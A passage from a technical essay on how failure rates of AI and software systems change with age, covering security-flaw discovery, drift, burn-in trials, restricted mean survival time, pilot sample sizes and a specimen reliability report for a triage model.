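The aneurysm test shows how much detection can vary between cases. The program marked an aneurysm in one artery in 93 percent of scans, but marked one in another artery in only 2.4 percent, perhaps because its training data contained few of the second type. If the program missed the same shares in real patients, 7 and 97.6 percent, and the second type grew from 1 to 5 percent of cases, with the rest being the first type, the overall miss rate would rise from about 8 to 12 percent. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the test used only one aneurysm in each place.

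The insurance model also did worse on claims from new healthcare providers. Its precision-recall score was 0.777 when nearly all the claims came from providers in its training data, but 0.677 when none did. A different share of denials could again explain part of that gap. If a vendor signs up new providers in its product's third year, the extra failures will come late in the product's life, but each new provider will have them from its first day of use.

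### The quiet period before security flaws appear

Ordinary software bugs tend to be found fastest just after release. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found a different pattern for security flaws. They studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including operating systems and web browsers. For each release, they compared the time until the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the second.

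In 431 releases, or 62 percent, the wait from release to the first flaw was longer than the wait from the first flaw to the second. The median wait for a first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54 (1.8 for major releases). If people found flaws at a constant rate, the first wait would be longer in only about half of the releases and the median ratio would be 1. An early failure period would make both figures even lower.

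Clark and colleagues call this quiet period a honeymoon and argue that attackers need time to learn new code. In their data, 77 percent of first flaws also affected earlier versions, so they had gone unreported for at least one release. The ratio was almost twice as high for flaws in new code as for inherited ones, which fits the idea that attackers find flaws faster in code they know.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Finding one flaw can help people find similar ones or attract more attackers, which would shorten the second gap even if the first gap were no longer than normal. Clark and colleagues mention this but leave it for later work. Some releases also shipped with flaws that were already public. Including those cut the median wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so users of a new release were less safe than the first figures suggest.

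The discovery of flaws can slow over several years. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) traced flaws in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, over 7.5 years and 15 versions. Reports of flaws already present in the first version studied fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the daily rate estimated by a fitted model fell from 0.051 at the start to 0.024 at the end. Even so, half of the reported flaws went undiscovered for more than 2.6 years.

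This long decline can follow a period with few reports. Ozment and Schechter counted five of the original flaws repaired or reported in the first half-year, 12 in each of the fifth and sixth, and no more than eight in any later half-year. But much of the code was older than the study, so the study's first half-year was not the start of that code's life. They also didn't know how much effort people put into finding flaws, so the drop in reports could reflect less searching.

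The decline may not hold for all software. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla could not rule out that security holes are found at a constant rate. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, they concluded that both became more secure with time.

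There does not seem to be a comparable test for AI systems. The registry by Kumar and colleagues includes many disclosed weaknesses in agents, but it lacks release dates, so nobody can use it to calculate the two gaps. Heavy attention to new models could shorten a quiet period, and so could any similarity to earlier models that attackers already know. Frequent replacement could hide the quiet period. If a company replaced its model every six weeks and flaws took a median of 110 days to appear, most versions would be gone before anyone reported a flaw in them. Those versions would look secure, although inherited flaws could survive for years.

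### Failures that start early and surface late

A failure discovered late may have begun much earlier. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) collected 36 incidents from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and the press, and classed 19 of them (53 percent) as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people learned of the problem from an audit, a review or a complaint. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure faults, five days for drift, and 30 days for failures of the tests and monitoring themselves, though this last class had only five cases.

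The way Bajaj selected the cases could bias these figures in both directions. An outage that engineers fix in ten minutes rarely reaches a court or a newspaper, so the share of silent failures is probably too high. A failure that nobody has discovered can't be in the collection, so the detection times are probably too short. At least one case, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, is ordinary software rather than AI.

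The labels cause further problems. Bajaj counts all five monitoring failures as silent by definition. Without them, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45 percent. The definition of "silent" also specifies a delay of weeks to months. Eight of the 13 safety and compliance incidents have that label, so the median delay for the class should be weeks, but it is three days. The label seems to mean only that no alarm sounded. A second engineer checked 20 incidents, but only for the type of failure.

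A more basic cause of delay in medical AI is that a hospital cannot tell whether a prediction was right until it knows the outcome. For Kopanitsa's diagnostic system, outcomes took two to eight weeks to arrive. At its average pace, the system would make roughly 2,000 to 10,000 more predictions in that time. Missing inputs and late data are visible immediately, so Kopanitsa recommends using them as an early warning.

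Many hospitals also check too rarely. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the monitoring of radiology AI as often manual, reactive and ad hoc. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that an average can hide worse performance for some groups of patients. For example, if the error rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent in a group that makes up 5 percent of patients, the overall rate rises only from 10 to 10.5 percent.

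When a fault is discovered, an operator that has kept the system's old outputs can check them to find out when the fault began.

### Adding the failures together

The table sorts the main kinds of failure by how their rate should change as a system ages. The evidence for drift and broken connections comes from AI systems in use, but the evidence for the security pattern comes only from ordinary software.

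| Kind of failure | Expected rate per task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Installation faults and bugs from an update | Falls | Staff find and correct them |
| Broken connections | Level | Other people's changes can come at any time |
| Rare inputs | Level, or rising if new users differ | The rate depends on the mix of cases |
| Drift | Rises until retraining | The training data become outdated |
| Newly found security flaws | May rise, then fall | Attackers learn the system, then the supply of flaws shrinks |

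These rates need not add up to a bathtub curve. Leaving security aside, suppose the total at age t, in months, is

r(t) = a × e^(−t/τ) + c + b × t,

where a is the initial rate of early faults, τ sets how long they last, c is the level part and b is the monthly increase from drift. The total falls at first only if a/τ is greater than b. Otherwise it rises from the first day, and the system has early faults but no early peak.

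With a = 10 failures per million tasks, τ = 1 month, c = 1 and b = 0.5, the total failure rate starts at 11, falls to a low of about 3 after three months, then rises to 7 after a year and 11 after 20 months. The curve has no long flat stretch, so no single figure describes the mature system.

Retraining removes the drift but may bring new faults. If each retraining restarts this curve, the average is 4.9 failures per million tasks when the system is retrained every three months, 4.2 when it is retrained every six and 4.8 when it is retrained every twelve. More frequent retraining is therefore not always better. Williams and colleagues found no significant difference between retraining every three months and every six, although their simulation did not include the bugs that a real update can introduce.

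## Is remaining lifetime after the early period a better measure?

Demographers report life expectancy at age one or five to leave out infant deaths, and engineers could report the remaining lifetime of systems that have survived the early failure period. This is a better guide than the mean lifetime for someone adopting a system that is past that period, but it misleads the first users of a new one. It also requires data on late life, which are rarely available for short-lived AI models, and it is unclear what remaining lifetime means when a system keeps running after it fails.

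### A proven system and a new one

In the 100-hour example, systems fail at a rate of 10 per 1,000 hours in their first 100 hours and 0.5 per 1,000 hours afterwards, and the first failure is final. On average, a new system lasts 799 hours, but one that has reached 100 hours lasts another 2,000. The larger figure is more useful to someone buying a system that has already run for 100 hours.

A buyer who expected a new system to last 2,000 hours would usually be disappointed. Half of new systems fail within 69 hours, 63 percent fail before 100 hours, and only 14 percent last 2,000.

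The remaining lifetime at 100 hours doesn't depend on how many systems fail before then. If the early rate were five times as high, fewer than one system in 100 would reach 100 hours, but the survivors would still last another 2,000 hours on average. A supplier that advertised only this number would gain nothing by preventing early failures.

Also reporting the share of systems that survive the early period solves most of this problem. The supplier could say that 37 percent reach 100 hours and that those last another 2,000 on average. It should also choose the starting age before seeing the results. The average remaining lifetime is 1,252 hours at age 50 and 1,819 at age 90, so a supplier could otherwise pick the age that gave the most flattering figure.

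Remaining lifetime is harder to define when failures recur. For a chatbot that gives some wrong answers every day, it could mean the time until the next wrong answer, the next serious incident or retirement. The retirement date may depend more on the company's release schedule than on reliability. The expected number of failures over a coming period is easier to interpret. If technicians repair the system in the example after each failure, a new one will have 1.45 failures on average in its first 1,000 hours, and one that is 100 hours old will have 0.5 in its next 1,000.

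### Lifetimes that nobody has observed

To calculate remaining lifetime, an analyst must know the survival function until the last unit fails. *On estimating the time to statistical cure*, a paper on cancer statistics, notes that the calculation generally requires extrapolating beyond the available follow-up. *Focused Information Criterion for Restricted Mean Survival Times* explains that censoring usually makes it impossible to estimate the full mean survival time.

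The recall data for AI medical devices show how much an estimate of remaining lifetime can depend on extrapolation. For devices that have gone one year without a recall, the mean time to a first recall would be about 107 years if the hazard of years four and five, 0.9 percent a year, continued forever. It would be about 62 years if the hazard rose back to the 1.6 percent a year of years two and three. Only 3.9 years of either estimate come from the period covered by the survival figures, and few devices will stay on the market for even 62 years.

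The same problem arises on a shorter timescale when companies replace AI models often. Suppose a company runs the systems in the 100-hour example continuously and replaces them all after six weeks, or 1,008 hours. Nearly two thirds of those that reach 100 hours will still be working when the company retires them. An analyst who divides their exposure by their failures will get 2,000 hours, which is the right answer only if the hazard would have stayed the same. If it would have doubled after six weeks, the true remaining lifetime would be about 1,365 hours, but the company's records would be the same.

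### The best length for a trial run

A manufacturer can turn new systems into proven ones by running them before delivery, as electronics makers do in burn-in. Whether a longer trial increases the remaining lifetime of the survivors depends on the formula

e′(t) = h(t) × e(t) − 1,

where e′(t) is the rate at which remaining lifetime changes with age. Each hour of running uses up an hour of life, which accounts for the −1. But a unit that survives the hour has also escaped a risk h(t) of losing e(t) further hours. Remaining lifetime therefore rises as long as the hazard is greater than 1/e(t), the same condition that determines whether a one-year-old can expect more years than a newborn.

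Mi (1995), in *Bathtub failure rate and upside-down bathtub mean residual life*, proved that if the hazard is bathtub-shaped, remaining lifetime rises and then falls. The best length for a trial run is therefore the age at which remaining lifetime peaks. In the invented life table, expected remaining lifetime rises from 38.3 years at birth to 53.4 at age five, then falls to 41.4 at age twenty. Mi also showed that a remaining lifetime that rises and then falls doesn't prove that the hazard is bathtub-shaped.

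If the hazard falls smoothly and wear later makes it rise, the best trial ends before the hazard reaches its lowest level. At that lowest point, the survivors will last less than 1/h on average because the hazard will rise later, so by the formula their mean remaining lifetime is already falling. If the hazard of a new unit is below 1/e(0), it is best to have no trial.

But a trial run doesn't make any system last longer. In the 100-hour example, each system built gives customers an average of 799 hours of service without a trial. With a 100-hour trial, the manufacturer has to build 2.7 systems for each one it delivers, and the average service per system built drops to 736 hours because the trial uses up 63.

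The trial has the advantage of making more failures happen in the factory instead of in customers' hands. If we ignore the cost of running it, the trial lowers the total cost per hour of service as long as each failure at a customer's site costs more than about $14 on top of the lost system. Mi (1996) considered costs of this kind in *Minimizing some cost functions related to both burn-in and field use*. In one version of the problem, Mi weighed the cost of obtaining a surviving component against the value of its mean life in use, and in another, against the cost of replacing components that fail in use. With a bathtub-shaped hazard, the cheapest trial always ended before the hazard stopped falling.

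### Why software needs a different kind of trial

Running identical copies of a program doesn't separate strong copies from weak ones, because discarding a copy that crashes leaves the same bug in all the others. A trial run makes the program more reliable only if someone finds the bug and fixes it in every copy.

Software trials can also be much faster. Each machine has to run through its own first 100 hours, so running more machines doesn't shorten the trial. With software, 1,000 copies running for an hour can expose as many faults as one copy running for 1,000 hours, provided that the faults depend only on the input and the inputs are equally varied. Extra copies don't help with faults that appear only after time has passed. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February would pass any trial that ended on the 28th.

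The length of a software trial should therefore depend on how much varied use it involves. Suppose a fault affects one task in 100,000 at random and a pilot handles 10,000 tasks a day. The chance of seeing the fault at least once in n tasks is about

1 − e^(−n / 100,000).

After 14 days, or 140,000 tasks, it is 75 percent, and after 30 days it is 95 percent. A pilot with ten times as many tasks a day would reach 95 percent in three days.

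A trial that finds no problems is still useful evidence, although its strength is hard to judge. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, studied how a company could start with a small fleet of driverless cars and expand it as evidence of safety accumulates. They consider design faults, which every car of the same type shares. They calculate the probability that a fleet will have no accident during a stated amount of future driving, rather than estimating a lifetime.

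For example, how confident should we be after 1,000 kilometres without an accident? If we treat every accident rate per kilometre as equally likely beforehand, the chance of getting through the next m kilometres safely, after n safe ones, is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

That gives 91 percent for the next 100 kilometres but only 50 percent for the next 1,000. Bishop and colleagues warn against choosing a starting assumption like this one merely because it is mathematically convenient. Their method uses only a few beliefs that an assessor can defend and derives the most cautious conclusion consistent with them.

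The "confidence horizon" is the amount of driving that stays within an accepted risk. A growing fleet uses it up faster. Suppose past driving justifies another 12,000 miles. A fleet that drives 1,000 miles a month could continue for a year, but if the fleet doubled every month, it would reach the limit in less than four months. Unlike remaining lifetime, this measure makes sense before anyone knows how long the cars will last, and a regulator can use it to decide how quickly a fleet may grow.

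### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable versions of themselves. The wait resembles a trial run, but that is not its stated purpose.

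*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the policy, also treats the two aims separately. It proposes five principles for legislation. Risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded outside evaluators are meant to reveal problems with a model, while "speed limits" are a separate principle. Amodei suggests an initial legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted as an experiment.

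A hazard curve can't show how long such a wait should be. Running a unit past the best burn-in age wastes some of its life, but with a speed limit, each extra day adds more delay, and someone must judge how much delay is worthwhile. Lifland (2026) judges the wait this way in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The forecasting model that Lifland's group uses predicts that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are highly uncertain and recommends a longer wait.

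Anthropic could still use the 14 days to look for faults. Of the seven chatbot and agent faults dated earlier, the companies acted on four within 14 days. But most of those products had very many users, and faults would probably appear more slowly in a model in limited use inside a company. OpenAI learned of three of its June 2026 agent incidents only in August or September. Two weeks is probably long enough to find obvious faults, but too short to show that a model has left its early failure period.

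### What other measures can show

Several other measures describe early failures better than remaining lifetime does. The table applies each to the 100-hour example.

| Measure | Question | Result in the 100-hour example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in the first 30 days (here, 100 hours) | How likely is a new system to fail early? | 63% | Leaves out later failures and repeats |
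| Age-specific failure rates | How often do systems of a given age fail? | 10 per 1,000 hours, then 0.5 | Requires exposure for each age |
| Cumulative failures by age | How many failures will a repaired system have had by a given age? | 1 by 100 hours, 1.45 by 1,000 | Counts minor and serious failures alike unless analysts separate them |
| Mean lifetime within a fixed window | How long will a system work before its first failure, counting only the first 1,000 hours? | 330 hours | Hardly changes if failures are rare |
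| Remaining lifetime | How much longer will a proven system last? | 2,000 hours | Leaves out systems that failed early |

The chance of failure in the first 30 days is the easiest of these measures for a new user to understand. Ren and colleagues estimate it for recalls of AI medical devices. For a typical radiology device, the estimated chance of a recall in that period is 0.31 percent with a clinical study (95 percent interval 0.07 to 1.33) and 0.42 percent without one (0.10 to 1.67). The intervals overlap almost completely, so these figures cannot show whether a study lowers the risk in the first month.

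The 30-day estimates also depend heavily on the fitted curve. At 0.31 percent, we would expect only about three recalls in the first month across the whole study, and most of the recalls that determined the curve's shape came much later.

Ren and colleagues also estimate that a device with no clinical study, and with usage problems reported in European safety notices, has a risk of 5.34 percent in the first 30 days and 48.8 percent in the first year. But they marked a problem as present if anyone had reported it by the end of their study. A hospital buying the device on its first day would not know whether such a notice was coming, so it couldn't use these figures to choose between new devices.

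Age-specific failure rates are the best starting point, because analysts can calculate several of the other measures from them. If every system has the same hazard and the first failure is final, the rates determine the survival function. If operators repair the systems, adding up the rates gives the cumulative number of failures.

When systems fail at different rates, the average rate isn't enough to calculate the share that will have at least one failure. In the earlier example of hospitals with good and poor data feeds, the average was 0.28 serious misrankings a month. If every hospital had that rate, 24 percent would have at least one in a month. With the different rates in the example, about 20 percent would, because many of the misrankings are repeats at the few hospitals with poor feeds.

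### A mean within a fixed window

Medical statisticians often avoid the problem of unobserved late life by stopping the calculation at a chosen time. They call the result the restricted mean survival time, and define it as

μ(τ) = ∫ S(t) dt, from age 0 to age τ.

In *Restricted mean survival time*, Royston and Parmar (2013) propose this measure for clinical trials in which the ratio between two groups' hazards may change over time. *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* describes it as the average number of days alive in the first τ days after treatment starts. The Kaplan–Meier method can allow for patients who leave the study before day τ, as it allowed for newer devices in the recall study.

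Lee and colleagues published the shares of AI medical devices that remained free of recalls over time. Assuming a constant hazard within each interval, these shares give a mean of 4.74 recall-free years out of the first five. If the hazard had been the same in all five years and the same 91.8 percent of devices had gone without a recall, the mean would have been 4.79. The two means differ by only about 20 days, even though the risk of a first recall in year one was 3.4 percent, twice the 1.7 percent expected under a constant hazard.

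The gap is small because 96.6 percent of devices complete the first year without a recall. The measure works much better in the 100-hour example, where early failures are common. The mean within the first 1,000 hours is 330 hours, compared with 787 if the failure rate had been low from the start.

The early risk is easier to see if we report time lost instead of time kept. Over five years, the average device loses 96 recall-free days, compared with 76 if the hazard were constant. Over the first year alone, it loses 6.2 days instead of 3.1. The shorter window shows this doubling clearly but leaves out everything after the first year.

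The restricted mean also gives each type of device the same weight, however many units a recall affects. In Lee and colleagues' data, 109 recalls for diagnostic or measurement errors covered 935,063 units, while 14 for physical hazards covered only 8,192. A device's recall-free time ends at its first recall, so the restricted mean doesn't show how long the problem lasts either. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

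### How much data does an early failure rate need?

A short trial without failures can't prove that failures are very rare. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons that if an event doesn't occur in n cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent interval for its probability is about 3/n, as long as n is more than 30. A surgeon with no serious complications in 100 operations could still have a true complication rate of up to about 3 percent.

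The rule comes from asking how high the probability p could be if there were still a 5 percent chance of seeing no events:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The same equation gives the number of hospitals a pilot needs. Suppose a fault would strike 5 percent of hospitals in their first month. A vendor needs 59 independent hospitals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, since the chance that it strikes none of them is 0.95^59, or just under 0.05. If the fault would strike 1 percent of hospitals, the vendor needs 299.

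Independence is a hard condition to meet. If the 59 hospitals belong to ten chains and the fault depends on software shared within each chain, the vendor has only ten chances to see it, and the probability of catching it falls from 95 to 40 percent. Adding patients at the same hospitals would not help, because the fault would affect either all of a chain's hospitals or none of them.

Measuring the rate of rare accidents requires far more data. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the average American driver's. Strong evidence from other sources can reduce this distance. If an assessor were already 90 percent confident that the cars' death rate was a hundredth of the average American driver's, 69 million miles would be enough.

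Even 69 million miles is far more than a company drives in the first month of a new service. A regulator therefore cannot estimate an early death rate for a newly opened city and has to rely on more frequent events, such as minor crashes or traffic violations.

Comparing early and late failure rates takes more data than spotting a single fault. Suppose a chatbot fails twice per million tasks in its first month and once per million afterwards. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a company would need about 16 failures in the first month, or 8 million tasks, even if it knew the later rate exactly. If it could compare the first month only with one equally busy later month, it would need about 49 early failures and 25 later ones, or roughly 25 million tasks in each month. These numbers assume that failures are independent. If failures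 came in clusters, the company would need more tasks.

A large chatbot could reach such numbers quickly, but many hospital AI systems never would. Their vendors could pool data from several hospitals or measure a more common kind of failure. They should also publish the uncertainty interval, since readers can easily mistake an early rate based on two or three failures for a precise one.

### A specimen report

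Pan and colleagues recommend a written "reliability case" that states what a system is for, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, how engineers measured and tested it, how they monitor it, and the limits of the evidence. A short report for an imaginary triage model could begin with these definitions:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and purpose | Version 4.2, which ranks adult emergency patients by urgency |
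| Operating conditions | Vital signs and laboratory results available; a nurse reviews every ranking |
| Failure | The nurse places the patient at least two urgency levels higher than the model did |
| Age | Days since the hospital began using version 4.2 |
| Sample | 60 separately run hospitals, each with about 100 patients a day |
| Monitoring | Weekly checks for missing inputs and a monthly count of failures |

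It would then give the results by age. Each row includes only hospitals that have completed that period, and the last column adds up the average number of failures per hospital.

| Days of use | Hospitals | Patients | Failures | Failures per 10,000 patients | 95% interval | Cumulative failures per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 60 | 180,000 | 72 | 4.0 | 3.1–5.0 | 1.2 |
| 31–90 | 50 | 300,000 | 45 | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 | 2.1 |
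| 91–180 | 30 | 270,000 | 27 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.5 | 3.0 |

The plain average is 1.9 failures per 10,000 patients. A new hospital that relied on it would expect about 0.6 failures in its first month, half the true average of 1.2. The report should also state that 39 of the 60 hospitals (65 percent, 95 percent interval 52 to 76) had at least one failure in that month.

The vendor should also check whether the rate fell only because fewer hospitals appear in the later rows. Suppose the 30 hospitals with a full 180 days of data had 35 failures among their 90,000 patients in the first month. That is 3.9 per 10,000, almost the same as the rate for all 60 hospitals, so the mix of hospitals doesn't explain the decline.

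No hospital stopped using the model in its first 30 days, but by the rule of three, up to 5 percent of similar hospitals might. No patient came to serious harm, so the upper limit on the rate of serious harm is about four per million patients if the cases are independent. The report would give no remaining lifetime, because the model keeps running after a failure. It would end by listing when its figures would no longer apply, such as after a new version of the model, after a change in the laboratory feed, or in use with children.
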